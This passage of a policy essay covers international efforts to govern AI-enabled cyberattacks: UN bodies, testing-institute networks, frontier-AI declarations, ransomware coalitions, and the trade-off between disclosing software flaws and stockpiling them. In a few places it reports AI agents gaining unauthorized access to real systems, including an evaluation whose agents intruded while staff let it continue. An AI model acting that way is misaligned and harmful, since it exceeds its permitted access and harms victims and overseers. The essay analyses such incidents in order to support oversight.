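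France asked countries to write rules together within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". According to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and rest on consensus. The United States and Russia were closer to each other than to France on this point, since both want control to stay national. China called for solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight.

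The United States had already stated its opposition in February, when Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that it "totally" rejects global governance of AI, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* traces the reasons to the AI plan of July 2025, in which the administration objected to burdensome regulation, cultural agendas at odds with American values and growing Chinese influence. The administration would rather spread American standards by selling American technology. This position still allows for exchanging warnings, and Washington has since agreed to discuss AI incidents directly with Beijing.

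The September meeting was a briefing, so the Council had no resolution to vote on. A binding resolution would need nine of the 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. The Council might act against a criminal group that all five wanted to stop, but it won't act against any of the five, which include the countries with the most capable state hackers.

### China's alternative in Shanghai

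China has meanwhile founded its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement to create the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system, although UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony.

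Those founders include 12 countries in Asia and 10 in Africa, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia and three Latin American states (Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela), according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members but was still being set up. China was the first to ratify the agreement, and a foreign ministry spokesman said the organisation would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries, according to Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

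RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) reports that WAICO's stated aims include wider access to AI and the promotion of safe and trustworthy AI. That could matter a good deal to a hospital in Tanzania, which has little chance of getting Mythos from Washington but could get a Chinese open-weight model and someone to teach its staff. WAICO looks much less promising as a way to get rivals to cooperate. The United States is not a member, and this administration seems unlikely to join a body that China founded and hosts. If WAICO writes its own definition of an AI incident, governments may also end up with two incompatible sets of reports.

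| Forum | Who takes part | What it can produce | What it could host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Mechanism | All UN members | Voluntary norms and recommendations, by consensus | Restraint, and contacts for warnings |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Assessments of evidence | Shared facts about AI incidents |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members | Summaries of debate | Common definitions |
| Security Council | 15 members, five with a veto | Binding orders | Action against a common enemy |
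| WAICO | 38 founders, without the United States | Still unclear | Training and access for poorer countries |

### Why the UN moves slowly

The Global Mechanism decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. The need for consensus keeps new commitments vague and can stop them altogether, as it did in 2017. But it also means Russia can't easily dismiss the 11 norms as Western rules, because its own expert helped write them and its diplomats have repeatedly endorsed them.

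Governments can also keep outsiders from taking part by objecting to their accreditation. Several non-governmental groups faced such objections this year, and Canada, Norway, Italy and Chatham House were among those who raised the problem at the July plenary, UNIDIR reports. Some states complained that this cut the forum off from expertise, while others replied that the agreed procedure allows objections and that they help keep politics out of the discussions. Losing that expertise is a serious handicap for a forum on cybersecurity, because companies and volunteers maintain most of the software.

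An older dispute is over whether the world needs a new treaty. Russia wants a binding one, and argues that states can ignore voluntary norms whenever they like. The United States and most European countries reply that the UN Charter and the laws of war already apply, and that states should follow those first. They also doubt that anyone could verify a treaty on cyberweapons, since an exploit is a file that fits on any laptop and is much harder to count than a missile. AI makes verification harder still, because the same model can find flaws for both defenders and attackers. Russia is right that the norms are weak, but a treaty that nobody could check would probably be just as weak and take years longer to agree.

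The two sides also mean different things by security. Western governments mostly talk about cybersecurity, the protection of computers, networks and data. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers information that a government considers dangerous, such as foreign articles that encourage protests. Kommersant's *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026) describes the Global Mechanism as a body for international information security and lists threats to sovereignty, territorial integrity and internal affairs as the top dangers. If a warning channel used that definition, China could report a critical news website as an attack and expect the United States to act. Any shared rules would therefore have to be limited to damage to systems and data.

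Even a clear rule would lack an enforcer. The Global Mechanism has no power to investigate an attack or to find that a state broke a norm. Governments that want to punish a violator have to organise sanctions themselves, usually with their allies.

### Have the norms changed what states do?

The norms had a bad start. On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all members to follow them. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, some for several hours. Britain and the United States later blamed Russian military intelligence. The WannaCry and NotPetya attacks came less than two years later, and Iran launched a cyberattack on Albania in 2022.

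The norm's wording also leaves gaps. It prohibits damage but does little to stop states from preparing to cause it. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that hid in American infrastructure, seems to have been preparing for a future conflict. If China admitted to the operation, it could say that it had not broken the norm, because the group had not yet damaged anything. *The New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid.

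Some evidence favours the norms. The ten countries then in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, endorsed all 11 in 2018 and later worked on a checklist for putting them into practice. The United States in 2017 and Britain in 2018 published their procedures for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. This fits the norm on disclosure, though WannaCry was probably a stronger reason for publishing them. When the United States condemned Iran for the attack on Albania, it cited the norm on critical infrastructure, so it could accuse Iran of breaking a rule that Iran had accepted. The accusation did not stop later attacks by the same group.

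The public record suggests that the norms have changed how governments criticise each other more than what their intelligence agencies do. The norms seem to fail most often when a state can gain from breaking them and can deny that it did. Their effect may be larger than it looks, since nobody can count the attacks that governments called off because of them.

Accidents with AI agents are different, because no government gains when a company's agent breaks into a foreign hospital during a test. A government that stays silent also risks being blamed for a deliberate attack. The thematic group on new threats could recommend that states require developers to report such accidents within hours, and that states then warn the victim's government through the directory. This would build on norms every member has already accepted, though it would still need consensus. The United States might resist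 a duty that exposed American companies to embarrassment or lawsuits. The duty would be easier to accept if the first message contained only what the victim needs to stop the agents, and fault were addressed later.

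## Could a smaller coalition or a network of testing institutes do it?

A coalition needs only its own members' consent, so it can start work while the United States, China and Russia are still arguing. Existing coalitions test AI models, fight ransomware and call for controls on frontier models. They look well suited to sharing warnings and helping victims, but they have little power over the American and Chinese companies that build the strongest models.

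If attackers locked the records of a county hospital in Kenya, the country could not ask NATO, the EU or the Five Eyes for help as a member, because it belongs to none of them. But it does belong to the network of AI testing institutes and the Counter Ransomware Initiative, and its president signed one of this autumn's two declarations on frontier AI.

### Ten testing institutes

In November 2024 AISI and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission formed a network. China was not among the founding members. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) chose four areas of work: research, testing, shared guidance on interpreting tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development.

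In December 2025 the network's members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Britain and the United States had dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes earlier that year.

The institutes have run joint tests, in which several of them examine the same model and compare results. In the first, in 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for general knowledge, made-up answers and skill in several languages. In 2025 they tested two models in ten languages and found that safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Another exercise that year covered AI agents, including their ability to hack. The testers learned mostly about method. An agent's score depended on settings such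 as the number of attempts allowed, and testers had to read the agents' logs to spot tasks that had failed for technical reasons.

Two institutes can report very different results for the same model if their test settings differ. Mythos Preview took over AISI's range The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose the British institute reports the success rate per attempt, 30%, while the Singaporean one gives the model ten attempts and counts any success. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. An official in Nairobi who read both figures might think they described different models.

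The network finished its first guide to good practice in time for a meeting in Seoul this July. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guide is for independent testers. The guide covers how to define the purpose of a test, make results comparable and draw out a model's full ability. The last matters because a tester who gives up early can make a dangerous model look harmless. The members plan to work on agents next.

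They also have to decide how much to publish. Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding sensitive material, such as hacking test sets and details of jailbreaks. That seems right, but the Kenyan institute would need another way to get this material if it wanted to repeat a test.

None of this is emergency work, and the mission statement does not provide for any. If an AI agent had attacked the Kenyan hospital, the network would have had no power to make a company switch the agent off, though the institutes could have tested afterwards whether a suspected model was capable of the attack. Membership also doesn't guarantee cooperation. Britain and the United States both belonged to the network in September, when the White House tried to delay AISI's access to new models.

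Turning the institutes into an emergency service would probably waste their skills, because national incident response teams already have contacts who answer at night. Those teams know less than the institutes about what particular models can do, so each institute could name an expert for them to call. This would need no treaty and very little money.

### Agreements between two countries

Two governments can often share more information than ten can. On 13 October 2026, Britain and Canada renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will exchange information on frontier models' abilities and risks, and use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports. The wider network can't share sensitive reports this way, because Kenya and Singapore have no access to those channels.

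The two countries will also work on compatible AI security standards, so that each can recognise practices that the other has approved. This could eventually save a supplier from proving the same thing twice, as the Common Criteria arrangement does for firewalls. They have only agreed to "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

Britain made a similar agreement with Norway on 12 November. It covers good practice in AI testing and links the two countries' cyber agencies. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreement creates no legal rights or obligations and depends on available resources.

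Bilateral deals are quick to sign but hard to extend to everyone. The network's ten members would need 45 of them to cover every pair. Governments start with the partners they trust most and that have the most to offer, so Kenya might wait a long time for a deal.

### Two declarations in one autumn

The first of this autumn's declarations appeared on 21 September, during the UN General Assembly. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Norway, Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had reached 21 by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

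The signatories refer to recent cases of AI systems "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and make three requests:

- Companies should develop open safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to trusted testing.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

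Asking companies for mandatory testing is odd, because a company can drop a rule it set for itself. Only governments can make testing compulsory, and neither of the governments that host the leading developers signed. Thresholds are more promising. If the threshold had been taking over a hardened network without help, AISI's December results on Zero Energy would have triggered a meeting. But the signatories did not name any thresholds or say what the states should do once they convened.

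Companies also signed the second declaration. President Emmanuel Macron hosted the talks in Paris on 9 November. The first countries to sign were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies alongside them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI.

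The United States did not sign, although its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the talks. China, Google and Meta also stayed out, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | September call | Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 21 countries and the European Commission by the second day | Nine countries by the second day |
| Companies | None | Nine or ten, depending on the list |
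| Notable absentees | United States, China, India, Britain, France, Japan | United States, China, India, Germany, Google, Meta |
| On testing | Compulsory before release | A common framework, with "non-sensitive" results published in a standard format |
| On incidents | Shared reports | Rapid alerts, and a possible cooperation mechanism |
| New institution | UN members should explore one | None |

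In Paris, the signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, particularly loss of control and misuse such as hacking. They want common technical standards and a public collection of testing methods and results, and they see a role for the network of institutes in making results comparable. This could commit developers to using the institutes' technical work, which they have not promised to do before.

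Developers also promised to be able to shut down models under their control, even during training and internal use. OpenAI and Hugging Face both signed, so the July intrusion is a fair test of that promise. OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the evaluation continue, so a shutdown mechanism would have helped only if someone had chosen to use it. Such a mechanism does not help with an open-weight model that somebody else is running. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people stripping safeguards from open-weight models but set no rule against it.

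The commitments on warnings are the weakest. Signatories recognise the value of agreeing on how to classify incidents and sharing news of serious ones, but they agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The declaration sets no deadline for reports and names no one to receive them. Stanciuc notes that it also lacks shared limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak.

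That criticism is fair, but countries can change their positions quickly. Britain, France and Japan did not sign the September declaration but signed the Paris one within two months. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both, and could begin exchanging incident reports without waiting for the others.

### What the Counter Ransomware Initiative has done

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In 2021 the United States brought together about 30 countries to fight it and left out Russia, where many of the gangs operate. That group, the Counter Ransomware Initiative, grew to 50 members by 2023 and 74 by October 2025. Neither Russia nor China has joined. Growth alone does not protect anyone, but a coalition can grow without the country that much of the danger comes from.

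Its best-known achievement is a 2023 pledge. Cybersecurity Dive reports that all 50 members, including the EU and Interpol, agreed that institutions under their national governments "should not pay" ransoms. The reasoning is that payments fund the next attack. A hospital that refuses to pay suffers the harm alone, while the benefit goes to future victims everywhere, so each victim has a reason to pay even if all would be better off if everyone refused. A joint pledge makes refusal a little easier to defend.

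The pledge does not stop businesses or lower levels of government from paying ransoms, according to Tech Newsday's *Forty-eight governments pledge not to pay ransomware gangs* (2023). Kenya's counties run most of its public hospitals, so the pledge would not cover the hospital in this example. American officials had considered a complete ban on ransom payments but decided against it. A ban is hard to defend when patients could die because doctors cannot see their records.

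The coalition's practical tools may be worth more to the hospital. In 2023 members launched platforms for exchanging signs of attack, one from Lithuania and another from Israel and the United Arab Emirates. The Counter Ransomware Initiative (2023) also announced a website, run by Australia, where a member can ask the others for help. Kenya could post a request there, but the other members have not promised to send anyone.

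Another tool is a shared blacklist of wallets, the accounts in which gangs receive cryptocurrency. The US Treasury pledged to supply data for it. If the Kenyan hospital's attackers demand payment to a wallet on the list, exchanges in member countries can refuse to turn the money into dollars or euros. Gangs can open new wallets in seconds, so the list works best when victims report quickly.

The initiative's results are hard to measure. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimated that ransom payments fell by roughly 35%, from a record $1.25 billion in 2023 to about $814 million in 2024. The fall came after the pledge, but police from about ten countries also seized the servers of LockBit, one of the biggest gangs, in February 2024, and more companies may have had working backups. The initiative may have contributed to all of this by bringing officials together, but there is no good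 way to separate its effect from other causes. Payments are also an imperfect measure, because a hospital that refuses to pay can still lose weeks of work.

Cooperation with companies remains a weak point. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise*, which describes a rehearsal in October 2025, finds that governments and companies both see serious gaps between the cooperation they want and what they have. The coalition may also be losing momentum. Its members held their 2025 summit in Singapore, the first outside the United States, and met there again this October with little publicity. Pérez-Alonso (2026), in *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*, questions whether the coalition still has the momentum to deal with a changing threat.

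A coalition against AI-enabled attacks could copy the blacklist, the help forum and the exchange of attack data almost unchanged. It could improve on the pledge by having members promise something outsiders can check, such as answering requests for help within a set time. It might not need to be a new body, since the Counter Ransomware Initiative already has 74 members and held its first event on using AI against ransomware in 2024.

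### Three designs for a new institution

Scholars have proposed stronger institutions, usually for AI safety in general. The best-known model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and inspects them to check that they are not diverting material to weapons. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues considered a similar organisation that would set safety standards, help governments apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. The third request in the September call is close to this idea.

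An AI version of the IAEA could offer Kenya training, equipment and expert help in return for accepting its rules, as the IAEA does for countries that want nuclear medicine. But to be useful, its inspectors would have to enter American and Chinese companies, and neither government has agreed to that. They would also be looking for software, which is easier to copy and hide than uranium.

Robert Trager, Ben Harack and colleagues proposed a different arrangement the same year, in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. An international body would set minimum standards, check whether each country's regulator enforces them, and certify countries on that basis. National regulators would inspect the companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and might also refuse to sell those countries the chips and other equipment needed to build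 AI.

The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, shows that such pressure can work. It has about 40 members, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. When it puts a country on its "grey list" for weak controls, banks become more careful about doing business there. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that listing reduces a country's capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP on average.

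But both the United States and China belong to the task force, so a country that ignores it risks losing business with the world's main financial centres. If Germany, Canada and Kenya were certified for AI and the United States was not, the three countries would have to ban products containing GPT-6, including some that defend their own hospitals, and would probably suffer more than OpenAI. The coalition would have some leverage through chip-making, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japan supplies other essential equipment. However, ASML depends on American parts, so the Netherlands could hardly use this leverage against Washington.

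The last design relies on rewards. Ho and colleagues also discuss an international partnership between governments and companies that would develop or buy advanced AI and share access to it. The vaccine alliance Gavi similarly pools money to buy vaccines for poorer countries. A version led by allies could buy vetted defensive AI for hospitals and their software suppliers, perhaps starting with the "trusted partners" that the G7 discussed at Evian. At $625 per scan, as in the earlier example, $6.25 million would pay for 10,000 scans but not the repairs.

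Such a partnership would suit Kenya well, because a non-member could receive help before accepting every rule. The partnership would still need American consent to share restricted models. The United States does join coalitions that it leads. IANS's *AI security* (2026) reports that Pax Silica, an American-led group concerned with AI, advanced manufacturing and economic security, had 24 members in June. One of its projects gives Panama $50 million in assistance for an AI logistics platform. Hospital security could become a similar project if American companies supplied the tools, but poorer countries would then depend even more on American goodwill.

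| Design | Who has to join | Leverage | What a non-member gains by joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency like the IAEA | Nearly everyone, including the United States and China | Inspections and technical help | Training, expertise and access to technology |
| Certification of countries | Enough large markets or chip suppliers to make exclusion painful | Trade bans and limits on exports | Continued trade with members |
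| Allied public-private partnership | A few donors and at least one leading developer | Subsidised access, which it can withdraw | Defensive AI and help using it |

For cybersecurity, the partnership looks like the best place to start, because a few governments could set it up and victims would benefit early. Certification might follow if the membership grew large enough. An inspection agency would first require an agreement between the United States and China.

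### The missing governments

A coalition without the United States or China could not bind the main developers to share access to their models or to accept most kinds of restraint. If the White House ordered OpenAI to withhold a model from British testers, OpenAI would have to obey, whatever it had signed in Paris, and no Chinese developer signed.

But governments can regulate what foreign companies sell in their markets. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, protect them against theft and report serious incidents, wherever the developers have their headquarters. It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A coalition that includes the EU therefore already has some binding rules, which other members could copy.

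This power has limits. A developer might stop selling in a small market rather than comply, leaving local defenders with weaker tools. The US might respond to European fines with tariffs. And a rule on what companies sell in Europe offers less protection against a model still being tested in California, as OpenAI's agents were in July.

Much of the help the Kenyan hospital needs does not depend on the developers. Other countries can send warnings, block the gang's wallets, lend specialists and help pay for backups without asking OpenAI or DeepSeek. The objection is therefore strongest against restraint and weakest against mutual assistance.

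A coalition should also make it easy for absent governments to join later. The September call and the Paris declaration stayed open to new signatures after their launch. Britain wants to broker a global agreement when it leads the G20 next year, and the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia. Members could let outsiders join one part at a time. For instance, a Chinese response team might report attacks already under way without its government accepting foreign tests of Chinese models.

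## Why do rival states hold back, and what could they safely share?

A coalition can do little to promote restraint without the United States and China, and both have reasons to hold back. Their intelligence agencies spy through flaws in commercial software that a security agreement would fix. Each government may also see anything that helps the other as a loss, even when its own hospitals would benefit.

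### One skill, two uses

Suppose the NSA finds a flaw in a records system that hospitals use in both Boston and Chengdu. It could tell the maker, which would make patients in both cities safer, or it could keep the flaw secret and use it to read a Chinese general's medical file or break into any ministry that runs the same code. The search is the same in both cases, so someone who watched the NSA's AI model read through the source code couldn't tell which the agency would choose.

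The tension between using software vulnerabilities for defence and using them for espionage is growing as AI discovery improves in both countries, according to an article introduced in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026). Neither government can fully secure its own hospitals and also keep its access to foreign ministries if the hospitals and ministries run the same software.

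Rivalry adds a second obstacle, because a state may reject a deal that benefits it if its rival would gain more. Suppose a joint patching programme is worth 5 to the United States and 8 to China, because Chinese hospitals have more old software (the numbers are invented). A government that cared only about its own gain would accept. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco described a state that also cares about its rival's gain, with a payoff of U = V − k(W − V). V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's, and k measures how much it minds falling behind. The American payoff here is 5 − 3k. If k is 1, the programme is still worth 2, but if k is 2, it is worth −1 and the United States refuses.

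The value of k should depend on the threat. Helping a hospital in Chengdu recover from ransomware a day sooner does not strengthen China's navy, so k ought to be close to zero for defences against criminals and runaway AI agents. It will be much higher for anything that also protects military networks. Another political scientist, Duncan Snidal, argued in 1991 that states worry less about gaps when many of them are involved, since a state that loses ground to one rival can gain on others. This offers little reassurance in frontier AI, where two countries are far ahead of the rest.

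### When does keeping a flaw pay?

The NSA's choice also depends on whether China will find the same flaw. In a simple example, disclosing the flaw has a value of 0, while keeping it secret has a value of 10 if China never finds it and −30 if China finds it and uses it against American hospitals. If p is the chance of rediscovery, the average value of keeping the flaw secret is 10(1 − p) − 30p, or 10 − 40p. Secrecy is therefore better than disclosure only if p is below 25%.

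These values are illustrative, but the cutoff is always the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the harm. If the harm from rediscovery would be only 10, because few Americans use the software, the cutoff rises to 50%. If the harm would be 190, because nearly every American hospital runs the software, the cutoff falls to 5%.

Two studies in 2017 tried to measure the chance of rediscovery. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation report, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private group they call BUSBY and checked how often somebody else had found the same flaw and made it public. This happened to 0.87% of the stockpile in a typical 90 days, 5.76% in a typical year, and about 40% over the full 14 years of data.

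Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, found that at least two separate parties had reported 340 (12.7%) of 2,679 serious flaws in four products. The rate was 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android phones. An earlier version had higher figures for the two browsers. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes in that version, and the October revision removed duplicates that came from Google's automatic testing or from one person reporting twice.

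Putting these rates into the example gives very different advice:

| Measured rate | Chance of rediscovery | Average value of keeping the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's stockpile, 90 days | 0.87% | +9.7 |
| RAND's stockpile, one year | 5.76% | +7.7 |
| Herr and colleagues, all four products | 12.7% | +4.9 |
| Herr and colleagues, Android only | 21.9% | +1.2 |
| RAND's stockpile, 14 years | about 40% | −6.0 |

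### Why the two studies disagree

The studies compared different groups. RAND looked at the overlap between the flaws found by one private team and those found by the public. Herr and colleagues looked at the overlap among people who report flaws openly, many of whom search the same popular programs for the same rewards. Ablon and Bogart suggest that private teams may also use other methods, since reading code by hand finds different flaws than feeding a program random input.

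They also covered different lengths of time. RAND could follow an exploit for years, while public reports mostly stop when a patch comes out, because few people report a flaw that the maker has already fixed. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the original report. The 12.7% is therefore not a yearly rate, and the true figure is probably higher. Some rediscoveries are also missing because of poor records. Two teams found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list credits only one of them.

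Even RAND's figures need to be read with care. A quarter of the exploits became public within about 18 months, although the average lifetime of 6.9 years seems to favour keeping flaws secret. The yearly rate of 5.76% looks inconsistent with that early loss, but it is a median across snapshots of the whole stockpile, while the lifetimes come from following 127 exploits from the day of discovery. Based on those lifetimes, the NSA in the example would reach its 25% cutoff in a year and a half.

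Neither study measured whether China secretly holds the same flaws as the NSA, which is what the NSA most needs to know. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this objection to RAND's figures. Ablon and Bogart accept the limit. They think the overlap between two spy agencies could be higher than the overlap they measured, because the agencies want similar flaws, or lower, because each needs only a few for any target. There is a little evidence from the Shadow Brokers leak, where one of five serious flaws had already turned up in other attackers' hands and been fixed. That would be an overlap of 20%, but Herr and colleagues rightly warn against relying on this figure, since nobody knows how much of the NSA's stockpile leaked.

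### Does AI make rediscovery more likely?

Maintainers of free software began to see more duplicate reports of flaws this spring. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, reported that separate groups using AI were finding the same flaws before the fixes came out. Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a program for sharing files between different kinds of computer, were duplicates. In the example, keeping a flaw would be worth −3.3 at that rate. But ROI AI (2026), a company that had reported about a dozen flaws to one large project, replied in the same discussion that it had seen little evidence of duplicates.

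Results from laboratory tests are mixed. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, took 95 flaws that their company's AI had found and gave ten cheap models the files containing them, without saying what was wrong. The best model found 65 over four attempts. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which anyone can download, found 62. Together, the ten models found 85. The models rarely found the same set twice, and a single attempt recovered on average about two-thirds of what four did, so a searcher gains a lot from trying again.

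David and Gervais (2026) got a much lower rate in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview in OpenBSD, FreeBSD, Linux and FFmpeg, giving each model the right files. The models found the target in only 6 of 54 attempts, and GPT-5.5 accounted for five of those successes. Usually a model settled on other suspicious code and stopped looking. Two of the three models carry version labels from mid-2025, including one that the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7, so the result may be a poor guide to the best models now.

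Part of the difference comes from the programming language. In *HoF-Bench*, the typical model found 81% of the flaws in JavaScript code, which is used for web pages, but only 31% of those in C, which is used for most operating systems and network equipment. All six of David and Gervais's flaws were in C. Spies presumably value flaws in C code most, because a single one can give access to a great many machines.

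Both tests also made the search easier by naming the files, and both used flaws that AI had already found. A flaw that a human expert found in 2019 after months of work may be harder for a model to find. The NSA therefore can't get a value for p from these tests.

Epoch AI, a research group, counted about 1,500 serious flaws reported by 21 organisations in June, more than 3.5 times the previous monthly record, according to The Decoder's *Security vulnerability reports have exploded since AI models started hunting for bugs*. If China's secret searches grew by the same factor and all flaws were equally easy to find, RAND's yearly rediscovery rate of 5.76% would rise to about 20%, and the 12.7% rate from Herr and colleagues to about 44%. These higher rates are inferred from two rough assumptions, and no one has measured them. Some of the extra reports probably come from previously unsearched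 programs, which would make the increase smaller.

AI has probably made rediscovery much more common for flaws in web software and popular free programs, but its effect on deeply buried flaws in operating systems is less certain. It is not clear that attackers have benefited yet. CyberScoop reports that VulnCheck found 1,061 flaws credited to AI in the first half of 2026, of which attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, about the same share as for all flaws. But the count of exploited flaws would not include any that a spy agency had used secretly.

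### Why a government might still keep it

IT Brief New Zealand argues that a higher chance of rediscovery pushes attackers to use a flaw sooner, before somebody else finds it and the maker fixes it. An agency that would have kept an exploit for a crisis might use it this month instead of disclosing it. Hospitals would then face more attacks in the short run, even if each flaw stayed usable for less time.

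Slow patching gives governments another reason to delay disclosure. Disclosure is worth zero in the example only if everyone installs the fix at once. In practice attackers learn from the patch too, and AI helps them, as Bagnall notes. If attacks on hospitals that patch slowly lower that value to −4, keeping the flaw secret is the better choice up to a 35% chance of rediscovery. This is a valid reason for secrecy, but a stronger one for faster patching, because keeping a flaw secret for another year neither removes it nor leaves the hospitals better prepared.

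A government could also protect itself quietly, by changing settings on its own networks or using a filter to block the attack, without telling the maker. Ablon and Bogart report that some people favour protecting the public the same way, with workarounds whose purpose the government doesn't explain. If this cut the harm of rediscovery from 30 to 10, the cutoff would rise from 25% to 50%. Quiet protection works best for a few thousand government machines. It would be hard to extend to every hospital without someone in Beijing noticing the new setting and investigating its purpose.

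If software contains so many flaws that an agency can find another, it loses little by giving one up. This answers the last argument for secrecy, that fixing one flaw hardly matters when there are so many. AI strengthens this answer by making flaws easier to find. If a replacement is so easy to find that keeping this particular flaw is worth only 2, the cutoff falls to about 6%, and RAND's yearly rate is already close to that.

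Unlike almost anything else a state could do to help protect its rival's hospitals, disclosing software flaws requires no trust. If the NSA discloses a flaw that China also holds, China loses the use of it as people patch, whether or not it discloses anything in return. Washington can therefore disclose more flaws out of self-interest. A joint promise to do so is harder because neither side could see which flaws the other had kept secret.

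### Accusations in both directions

Each side can also point to things the other has already done. American agencies said in February 2024 that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group inside US infrastructure, had kept its access to some victims for at least five years. The group spent more than 300 days in the network of a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. Salt Typhoon, another group that the United States links to China, broke into American telephone companies and collected records of who had called whom.

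Salt Typhoon's work was spying, which most governments do and few expect to stop. Volt Typhoon is more worrying because its targets included a town's water utility, which has few secrets worth stealing, so disruption is the more likely purpose. China denies responsibility for both, and a Chinese government centre has called Volt Typhoon an American invention. But in April 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials at a private meeting in Geneva had linked the infrastructure attacks to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an indirect admission.

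Beijing makes similar charges. In April 2025, police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and accused them of cyberattacks during the Asian Winter Games. That October, the Ministry of State Security said the NSA had used 42 hacking tools against the National Time Service Center, which supplies the standard time that China's banks, power grid and telephone networks depend on. Outsiders can't easily confirm these particular claims, but the general charge is well founded, because documents that Edward Snowden leaked show that the NSA broke into the servers of the Chinese company Huawei.

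The newer disputes are about AI itself. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the distillation advisory of September 2026 named six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and described the copying as "industrial-scale". Beijing called the advisory groundless. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation in July as a standard technique. An American official said that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people who know the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

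This dispute makes even defensive help look risky. If a Chinese hospital's software supplier could use Mythos to search its code for flaws, somebody could save the model's answers and train a Chinese model on them. A service that returned only a list of the flaws would give away much less than one that also showed the model's reasoning, but Washington would still have to trust that the customer was protecting a hospital.

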